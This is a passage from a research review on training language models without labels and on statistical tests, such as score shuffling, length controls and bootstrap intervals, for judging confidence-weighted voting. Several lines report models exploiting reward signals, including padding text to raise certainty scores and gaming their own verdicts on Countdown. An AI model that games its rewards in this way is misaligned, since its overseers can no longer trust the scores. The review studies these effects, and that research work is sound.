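On one reading, this training only brings out ability the model already had. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, it ended with its original answer on 22 of them, right or wrong, and favored that answer more strongly. In another run, they trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, and accuracy on other contest problems still improved. Labels that were almost all wrong can't have taught the model the right answers, so a general change such as better formatting is a more likely cause.

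The other reading is that the model gains correct information about a problem from its training on other problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Each update combines the changes from all the questions in a batch, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. The result therefore depends on how the errors add up. A hundred errors of length 1 in unrelated directions have a sum of length about 10, while a hundred in the same direction have a sum of length 100.

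The researchers tested this by using known answers to label Qwen3-1.7B's responses right or wrong, reversing some of the labels, and comparing the resulting update with the one from the correct labels. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposing directions. Estimates of the cosine can come out slightly above 1.

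| Labels reversed | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors barely changed the direction, even at a rate of 30 percent, but errors that followed a common rule ruined it. The majority reward scored 0.997, so its errors had about the same effect as random ones. Intuitor's reward scored 0.90 because it favors confident text on every question.

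Part of the explanation is that many rewards are still correct when the majority answer is wrong, which *TRUER* (2026) calls the "lucky hit" effect. Every response with a different wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0. In the toy example's starting state, that is 30 percent of the responses. If the errors were more scattered, it would be most of them.

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B for 20 updates with the majority reward. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, which were held out from training, the majority answer became right on 13 of the 66 problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as new samples alone would produce. It became wrong on only 4.4 percent of the problems where it had been right. Sharpening each problem's own answers can't produce these corrections, so some correct information moved between problems.

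Most of the improvement was sharpening, however. On all of MATH-500, single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points, but the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 percent. Training with known answers raised the vote's accuracy to 84.5 percent.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems during test-time training and found a less favorable balance, with more problems going from right to wrong than the model truly learned to solve. Once the vote had settled on a wrong answer, the damage was permanent. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, tested on new problems after a short run. Test-time training returns to the same problems many times, so a wrong label can keep affecting the model's answer to the problem it came from. Wilson and colleagues expect their result to fail under those conditions.

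Their result, which suggests that large batches help, also fits with Ding's, which suggests that large training sets hurt. In both, an update adds up whatever the problems have in common, which early in training is mostly a correct signal. But Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of successive updates shared a small component, which made them accumulate slightly faster than random errors would. Over hundreds of updates, such a bias could become the shared push in Ding's model.

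### Stopping early and checking from outside

Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at almost the same update on every test set they tried. A developer can therefore label a small set of problems, measure accuracy on them during training, and keep the checkpoint that scores highest. Labeling 1 percent of the DAPO dataset, or about 170 problems, was enough to find the peak. Early stopping keeps the average gain but doesn't correct wrong answers that the model has already become more certain of.

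They also found two ways to delay collapse without labels: training on only the third of the problems with the strongest majorities, or taking all the majority answers from the starting model and never updating them. Frozen answers are harder to exploit than the frozen scorer in Intuitor, because a model can raise a certainty score by adding irrelevant text but can match a frozen answer only by giving that answer. The drawback is that wrong answers in the frozen set are never corrected. Wilson and colleagues also found that frozen answers provided much less of the correct update than answers from the current model, even though they were almost as accurate.

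*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong. That should remove many accidental majorities, but not errors the model makes nearly every time. In Ma and Zhang's tests, such strongly favored errors accounted for about a third of the wrong votes.

An outside check can catch those errors. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared ordinary majority training with a version that left out every problem whose majority answer was wrong. The ordinary version improved and then deteriorated quickly, while the filtered one remained stable. In the ordinary version, the majority answers became less accurate for some time before performance dropped, so each round trained on worse labels than the last. The filter requires knowing the correct answers, so the experiment is more useful as evidence of what caused the collapse than as a way to train without labels.

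Asking a model to check its own work may help when checking is much easier than solving. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. He and colleagues rewarded two Qwen3 models according to their own verdicts on their solutions, which worked much better than an entropy reward. The verdicts became less accurate around update 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising. He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the verdict comes from the model that wrote the solution. The method also depended on the model's ability to follow the checking prompt. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60 percent accuracy to more than 80 with both prompts they tried, but the version without instruction tuning improved with only one.

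## Which tests separate useful information from repeated error?

A selector can beat a plain vote for reasons unrelated to the quality of its scores. Random weights can change the result of a close vote, short responses may be right more often, and if a method draws extra samples, its gain may come from those samples. The tests of these explanations that take the least compute need only stored samples, their scores and the correct answers. Matching length and format can require new samples, and altering the reasoning requires scoring every sample again.

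### Shuffle the scores within each question

A permutation test randomly shuffles the scores among each question's samples and repeats the weighted vote, perhaps 1,000 times. The samples, the answers and the set of scores stay the same, so shuffling removes only the link between each score and its sample. If the real scores do no better than the shuffled ones, the scores did not improve the vote.

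On the coat question, the model stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 for the correct samples and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 for the wrong ones. Shuffling randomly assigns two of these five scores to the correct samples, and the correct price wins the vote if those two add up to more than 1.65, half of the total. Only one of the ten possible pairs does, 0.9 and 0.8. The correct price therefore wins with the real scores but would win only 10 percent of the time with shuffled ones. One question is weak evidence, but the same comparison over several hundred questions can be quite precise.

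A plain vote is not a good enough baseline here, because random weights change the result too. The plain vote on the coat question is always wrong, while a randomly weighted one is right 10 percent of the time. Random weights help where the correct answer narrowly trails and hurt where it narrowly leads. They act much like a vote with fewer samples, whose effective number is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

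For Borda voting with $p = 1$, this is about three quarters of the samples drawn. For a filter that keeps the most confident tenth of the samples, the matching control is a vote over a random tenth. For best-of-N, the control is one sample picked at random.

The shuffle has to move scores only among samples of the same question. Suppose all samples of a question get the same score, and scores differ only between questions. Weighting the vote by these scores gives the same result as a plain vote. Shuffling them across the whole benchmark would give each question a mix of high and low weights and make the vote noisier. The real scores could then look better than the shuffled ones even though they are useless for choosing among a question's samples.

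In a vote, it is safer to remove samples without a readable answer before shuffling the scores. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which uses randomized scores as a control when scoring single steps in an agent's run, points out that if some scores are tied, shuffling all of them and then dropping some steps can produce different ties from shuffling only the steps that remain. Its results also show why the control matters. At the largest budget, confidence scores gained 8.5 points over plain reruns but only 3.3 over a random baseline, with a 95 percent interval from −2.5 to 15.4, on 30 runs.

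Bahuguna describes a score that would probably fail this test, the margin between the log-probability of the option letter the model wrote and that of the most probable other letter. A margin above 10 means the chosen letter is more than 22,000 times as probable as any other. On GPQA Diamond, with all questions pooled, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's samples with a margin that large was 5.9 points higher among correct samples than among wrong ones. Within questions, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 2.2. Even samples that disagreed with the majority had a median margin of at least 20.4. By the time the model writes the letter, its reasoning has already settled on an answer, whether or not other samples reached the same one.

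A score that passes has some link to correctness within a question. The link could still be length or style.

### Split the mixed questions by which answer leads

A selector can correct many wrong votes but spoil about as many right ones, which overall accuracy can hide. Korman (2026) gives a clear example in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*. Korman trained a copy of the small model Qwen3-0.6B to reconstruct the reasoning from a question and an answer. A sample's score is the average log-probability this copy assigns to the sample's reasoning. The training used samples labelled right or wrong, so the score isn't purely the model's own signal.

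With 32 samples per question, the inverse model chose correctly on 76.5 percent of the mixed GSM8K questions, while a majority vote did so on 75.4 percent. Korman then split the questions by whether the correct samples were in the minority.

| Questions | Number | Random pick | Majority vote | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct samples in the minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
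| GSM8K, correct samples in the majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

On GSM8K, the inverse model got about 27 more questions right than the vote in the first group and about 23 fewer in the second. These two large differences nearly cancel, so the methods almost tie overall.

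In the first group, even a random pick beats the vote, by 21.7 to 19.3 percent, because any method that follows the majority less closely will look good where the majority is wrong. Beating the vote there is therefore not evidence of real information. The inverse model's 38.3 percent is such evidence because it is well above the random pick. The model's own log-probabilities chose correctly on 63.1 percent of all the mixed GSM8K questions, slightly below a random pick at 63.8 percent, but Korman did not split that result by group.

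Korman describes the minority group as the questions where the model's consensus is wrong and writes that a vote must do no better than a random pick there. The Countdown results contradict this, since the vote was right almost twice as often as a random pick. Wrong answers to these puzzles vary widely, so a correct answer can get the most votes with far less than half of the samples. To isolate repeated error, the test should split questions by whether the correct answer gets the most votes.

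Splitting questions by whether the most common answer is right can bias the test if the same 16 samples are used to sort the questions and to score the vote. The vote then scores zero by definition on questions where a wrong answer leads, and some questions fall in that group only by bad luck. It is safer to sort the questions with half of the samples and test the selectors on the other half. Bahuguna measured how much this kind of reuse can inflate a result. A hypothetical selector that always uses the best number of votes for each question, up to 32, lost 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama when one set of samples was used to choose the number and another to score the result.

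### Follow accuracy as the number of samples grows

If a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that a plain vote returns the correct one falls toward zero as the number of samples grows, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves. A benchmark's average curve can hide this completely. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) plots five curves for questions with two possible answers. All five start at 75 percent with one vote, then stay level, rise, fall or change direction. The average can hide the decline because gains on some questions can exactly cancel losses on others. If the model is right with probability $q$ on half the questions and $1-q$ on the other half, average accuracy is 50 percent for any odd number of votes, even as accuracy rises on one half and falls on the other.

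Three invented benchmarks with two possible answers show how far the curves can diverge.

| Chance of a correct sample | 1 vote | 5 votes | 25 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every question | 75% | 90% | over 99% | 100% |
| 100% on three quarters of the questions, 0% on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 100% on 60% of the questions, 37.5% on the rest | 75% | 71% | 64% | 60% |

The useful plot shows accuracy against the number of samples, only for questions where the model's most common answer is wrong but it sometimes gives the right one. On these questions, the accuracy of a plain vote must eventually fall. If the accuracy of a weighted vote also falls, the scores are too weak to outweigh the common wrong answer, and more samples will only make that answer more likely to win. If it levels off above the accuracy of a vote with shuffled scores, the scores correct some of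 these errors. If best-of-N accuracy rises and then drops below that of a random pick, wrong samples have the most extreme scores.

Real benchmarks contain enough of these questions to matter. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated votes on GPQA Diamond as if every question had the same average accuracy and wrong answers were spread evenly. In three of four comparisons with GPT-4.1 data, the simulation produced wrong majorities at most 0.6 percent of the time. The real share was between 42 and 60 percent.

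The same study also tests why wrong samples agree, using several separate runs of many samples for each question. For each run, the researchers use the other runs to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulate a run of independent samples with those frequencies and compare the agreement in simulated wrong votes with the agreement in real ones. For five open-weight models, on both GPQA Diamond and AIME, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. Each model simply favored certain wrong answers and would favor them again in a new run.

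For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78 percent on AIME. Samples within a run agreed more than predicted from the other runs, so something may have varied from one run to the next. If so, spreading the samples over several runs would help a little. But the GPT-4.1 data was collected differently from the open-weight data, so the study can't be used to separate an effect of the model from an effect of the collection process.

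### Keep the answers as well as the marks

Splitting questions by the leading answer and plotting votes both require every sample's final answer. Many published logs record only whether each sample was right, which is enough to calculate coverage but not the accuracy of a vote.

*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which 8 of 20 samples are correct and 9 of the 20 are drawn for a vote. If all 12 wrong samples give the same answer, the correct answer needs at least five votes, and the vote is right 20.5 percent of the time. If the wrong samples all give different answers, two votes are enough, and the vote is right 97.8 percent of the time, even though the log of right and wrong marks is the same in both cases.

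Across a benchmark, the uncertainty is smaller but still large. For votes of nine on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with up to ten options, the marks alone left a range of 16 to 33 points, depending on the model. Recording how many samples had no valid answer and how many options each question had narrowed the range to between 8 and 14 points. Going from 9 votes to 17 made a difference of only 0.2 to 0.6 points on average, so even these fuller logs weren't enough to tell whether the extra votes helped.

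Researchers usually estimate a vote's accuracy by drawing random subsets from the stored samples. Gui and colleagues instead use the count of each answer to calculate the exact average accuracy over all possible subsets. In 14 of 15 tests, this was faster than drawing 2,000 random subsets.

The result still depends on how a program reads the answers, because strict parsing or grouping invalid samples together can make samples that never agreed look like a repeated error. On MATH-500, accepting only answers in the last box of a response, instead of parsing the response with a mathematical checker, left 36.5 percent of one model's samples without an answer and cut the vote's accuracy from 54.9 to 37.4 percent. On an older collection in which 22.6 percent of the samples were invalid, counting them all as the same wrong answer instead of leaving them out changed accuracy by up to 49 points.

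### Match length and format

A score can pass the permutation test because correct samples happen to be shorter. The simplest control is a selector that uses only length, such as the one in Korman's results that returns the sample with the shortest reasoning.

| Selector, 32 samples | Mixed Countdown questions | Mixed GSM8K questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Model's own log-probability | 75.7% | 63.1% |
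| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |

On Countdown, selecting by log-probability beat a random pick by almost 20 points, but choosing the shortest response beat log-probability by another 11. A model that has to try many combinations writes a long response and often fails, so length provides much of the information about whether an answer is correct. The inverse model beat choosing the shortest response on both tasks, so length alone cannot explain its advantage.

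A stricter version of the permutation test exchanges scores only between samples of similar length. Any advantage the real scores keep must then come from something other than length. The same method works for other surface features, such as the share of digits or the position of the final answer. It complements the text-only classifiers that researchers use as controls for probes.

If a method draws its extra samples in a different format, a test of that method needs to control for format at the sampling stage. In *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, Zheng and Kurban (2026) tested a selector for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The selector first draws eight responses with written reasoning. It then crops, rotates or otherwise alters the image in six ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged, and draws four short answers for each version.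 Answers that reappear across the altered images get more weight, on the theory that they depend on the image rather than on a guess from the question's wording.

The control also adds 24 short answers to the same eight reasoned responses, but it draws the short answers from the original image and takes a plain vote over all 32. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | Vote of 8 reasoned responses | Selector with altered images | Control with the original image |
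|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 54.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| MATH-Vision | 25.6% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| MMMU | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| ViLP | 53.2% | 52.3% | 53.7% |

On TextVQA, which asks questions about text in photographs, the selector scored 31.8 points above the usual baseline but 1.3 points below the control, with an interval from −3.4 to 0.8. The whole gain over the baseline came from adding short answers. Part of it could come from reasoned responses being cut off at their 256-token limit, but the control removes that effect too.

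Established confidence methods needed the same correction. On TextVQA, Borda voting with self-certainty reached 88.1 percent and CISC reached 88.0 percent, both more than 33 points above the vote of reasoned responses but within half a point of the control. Picking the single sample with the highest self-certainty gave 47.1 percent, while picking the one with the lowest entropy gave 84.0 percent. The most likely explanation for this gap is that the two scores favored different formats, since short answers were much more accurate than reasoned ones.

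Zheng and Kurban also found that a signal can depend on the image and still be useless for selection. In an earlier run, replacing the altered images with blank ones cut the selector's accuracy on TextVQA from 87.7 to 7.9 percent, so its score clearly depended on the image, but using that score didn't improve the choice. Both models in the study are small and open-weight, and a stronger one might behave differently.

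A fair test also gives the baseline any extra computation the method uses. Ma and Zhang used eight responses from a stronger model to correct the 16-sample vote of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but a vote over those eight responses alone was more accurate than the combination at every agreement threshold.

### Disturb the reasoning and score it again

If a score reflects the quality of an argument, it should select less well after someone damages the argument. Kim and Kim, whose finding about the links between reasoning steps came up earlier, tested this with ten samples per question from three models. They used self-certainty, average log-probability and entropy to choose a sample, and then recomputed the scores in several ways:

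- hiding the earlier steps from the model while it scores each step, or hiding the question as well
- having a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, compute the scores
- shuffling the sentences of each response, rewording them, or cutting off the end

The samples and their final answers stayed the same, so only the choice among them could change. The table shows the average accuracy of each of the three scores over five benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic.

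| Model | Undisturbed | Earlier steps hidden | Question hidden too | Small scorer | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 49.4% | 48.3% | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% | 31.6% | 33.0% |

The paper's text reports a 6.9-point drop for Phi when the earlier steps are hidden. That drop almost certainly comes from a copying error, because four of the five undisturbed Phi results in the corresponding table are identical to Qwen's. In the paper's other tables, Phi's undisturbed average is 31.9 percent, and hiding the steps didn't change it.

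These averages support the claim that damage to the reasoning hardly matters, but they combine scores that moved in opposite directions. For Llama on MATH-500, average accuracy was 36.0 percent with either scorer. The small scorer lowered accuracy from 46.2 to 38.0 percent for self-certainty and from 40.8 to 36.4 percent for entropy, but raised it from 21.0 to 33.6 percent for log-probability. Log-probability had probably been choosing worse than chance, in which case adding noise would improve its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that a random sample from Llama 3.1-8B is right 43 percent of the time on the same benchmark.

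Self-certainty alone was more sensitive to the small scorer and to shuffled sentences than the averages suggest. Over all models and benchmarks, its accuracy fell from 38.7 percent to 36.5 percent with the small scorer and to 38.3 percent with shuffled sentences. The clearest losses were for Qwen on GPQA Diamond, where accuracy fell from 52.0 percent to 45.0 percent with the small scorer and to 44.4 percent with shuffled sentences, a loss of about 14 and 15 of the 198 questions, respectively.

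Stable accuracy means little if the undisturbed score barely beat a random pick, because it then had almost nothing to lose. Phi's selections on GPQA Diamond were right 24.9 percent of the time, and the paper appears to put random selection at 23.9 percent. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. The opposite problem affects the rewording and cutting tests, which used only Qwen on MATH-500. Accuracy there was about 94 percent, so most choices were probably right whatever the score. A better measure is the share of the gain over chance that survives:

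$$\frac{\text{accuracy with disturbed scores} - \text{random accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with real scores} - \text{random accuracy}}$$

Kim and Kim don't report random accuracy for every model and benchmark, so their tables aren't enough to calculate this share. Another weakness of the cutting test is that the paper gives the cut-off lengths in tokens but compares them with an average response of 22,000 characters, perhaps 5,500 tokens. If the lengths really are in tokens, a limit of 10,000 wouldn't shorten a typical response.

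They also propose a score that should depend more on the argument, specifically on the links between steps. It equals ordinary self-certainty minus half of the self-certainty computed with the question and earlier steps hidden. The score was hardly better than self-certainty at selecting samples, with an average accuracy of 39.1 percent compared with 38.7, and it was ahead on three of the five benchmarks. It was slightly better at detecting coherent reasoning, since it reacted more strongly to damage, losing 4.0 points with the small scorer and 1.0 with shuffled sentences, compared with 2.2 and 0.5 for self-certainty.

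### A worked test plan

In this invented example, a developer wants to know whether to weight votes by a confidence score. A model answers 100 questions with 16 samples each, and the developer stores every answer, score and response length. All 16 samples are right on 45 questions and all are wrong on 15. Of the 40 mixed questions, the correct answer leads the vote on 24 and a wrong answer leads on 16. The developer has already chosen the weighting formula using other questions.

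| Rule | Correct answer leads (24) | Wrong answer leads (16) | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 15.6 | 4.0 | 64.6 |
| Plain vote | 24 | 0 | 69 |
| Weighted vote, shuffled scores | 23.0 | 1.2 | 69.2 |
| Weighted vote, real scores | 23 | 6 | 74 |
| Weighted vote, shorter responses count more | 23 | 4 | 72 |
| Weighted vote, scores after shuffling sentences | 23 | 5 | 73 |

The last column includes the 45 questions the model always gets right. The figures for a random pick and for shuffled scores are averages over many repetitions.

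In the permutation test, only one of 1,000 shuffles gets 74 or more questions right, so the score is very likely linked to correctness on these questions. The real scores produce six rescues and one regression. Random weights also lose about one question where the correct answer leads, so that regression isn't evidence against the score.

Next, the developer draws 64 new samples for each of the 16 questions on which a wrong answer was the most common. The same wrong answer is again the most common on 12 questions. On the other four, the correct answer is now the most common, so those four were in the group by chance. The curves for the remaining 12 questions show how many each rule answers correctly on average.

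| Samples per vote | Plain vote | Shuffled scores | Real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.3 | 4.2 |

The plain vote converges on the wrong answers because the model favors them. The weighted vote levels off at about four questions answered correctly, so weighting by the score corrects a third of these errors, and drawing more samples doesn't correct the rest.

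A vote that simply favors shorter responses gets 72 questions right without using the score, compared with 74 for the score-weighted vote. When the developer shuffles scores only among samples of similar length, the average is 72.1, and 120 of 1,000 shuffles reach 74 or more. Length could therefore explain more than half of the weighted vote's advantage over fully shuffled scores, and the rest could be chance. The weighted vote also keeps 79 percent of its advantage over random weights after the sentences in the reasoning are shuffled, (73 − 69.2) / (74 − 69.2), so the score hardly depends on the order of the argument.

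The permutation test treats the 100 questions as fixed. To see how much the result might vary with other questions, the developer uses a question-level bootstrap, as Zhou and colleagues did. The developer draws 100 questions from the original 100 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the difference between two rules. After repeating this 10,000 times, the developer takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

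| Comparison | Questions only the first rule gets right | Questions only the second gets right | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scores and plain vote | 6 | 1 | +5 points | 0 to +10 |
| Real scores and length | 4 | 2 | +2 points | −3 to +7 |

Ma and Zhang use the same procedure, but their questions come from five contests, so they draw 30 from each and keep different models' results on the same question together. They also flag intervals that collapse to a single value. If the weighted vote here had made no regressions, no resample would contain any, and the bootstrap interval for the regression rate would contain only zero. But with 69 correct votes that could have regressed, a true rate of up to about 4 percent would still be compatible with seeing none.

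More samples per question would barely narrow these intervals, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having only 40 mixed questions. If the score kept its 2-point lead over length and the two rules still disagreed on 6 percent of questions, the developer would need about 570 questions for the interval to exclude zero.
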